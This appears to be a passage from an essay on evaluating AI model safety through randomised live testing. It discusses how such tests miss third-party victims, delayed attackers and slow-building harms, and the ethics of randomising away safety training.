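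Live tests also leave out most of the people a model can affect. If a new version writes more convincing scams, the victims are not among the randomised users, so their losses won't appear in the results. Attackers may ignore a version that only a small share of users can reach, then find its weaknesses within days of the full release. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, may not develop before the test ends.

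Randomising users between two releases measures the combined effect of everything that changed between them. To isolate the effect of the safety training, the developer would have to randomise users between two versions of the new model, one with that training and one without. This is hard to justify if the developer already believes the training prevents serious harm. It is easier when there is real doubt about whether a change helps, which is also when doctors consider it acceptable to randomise patients.
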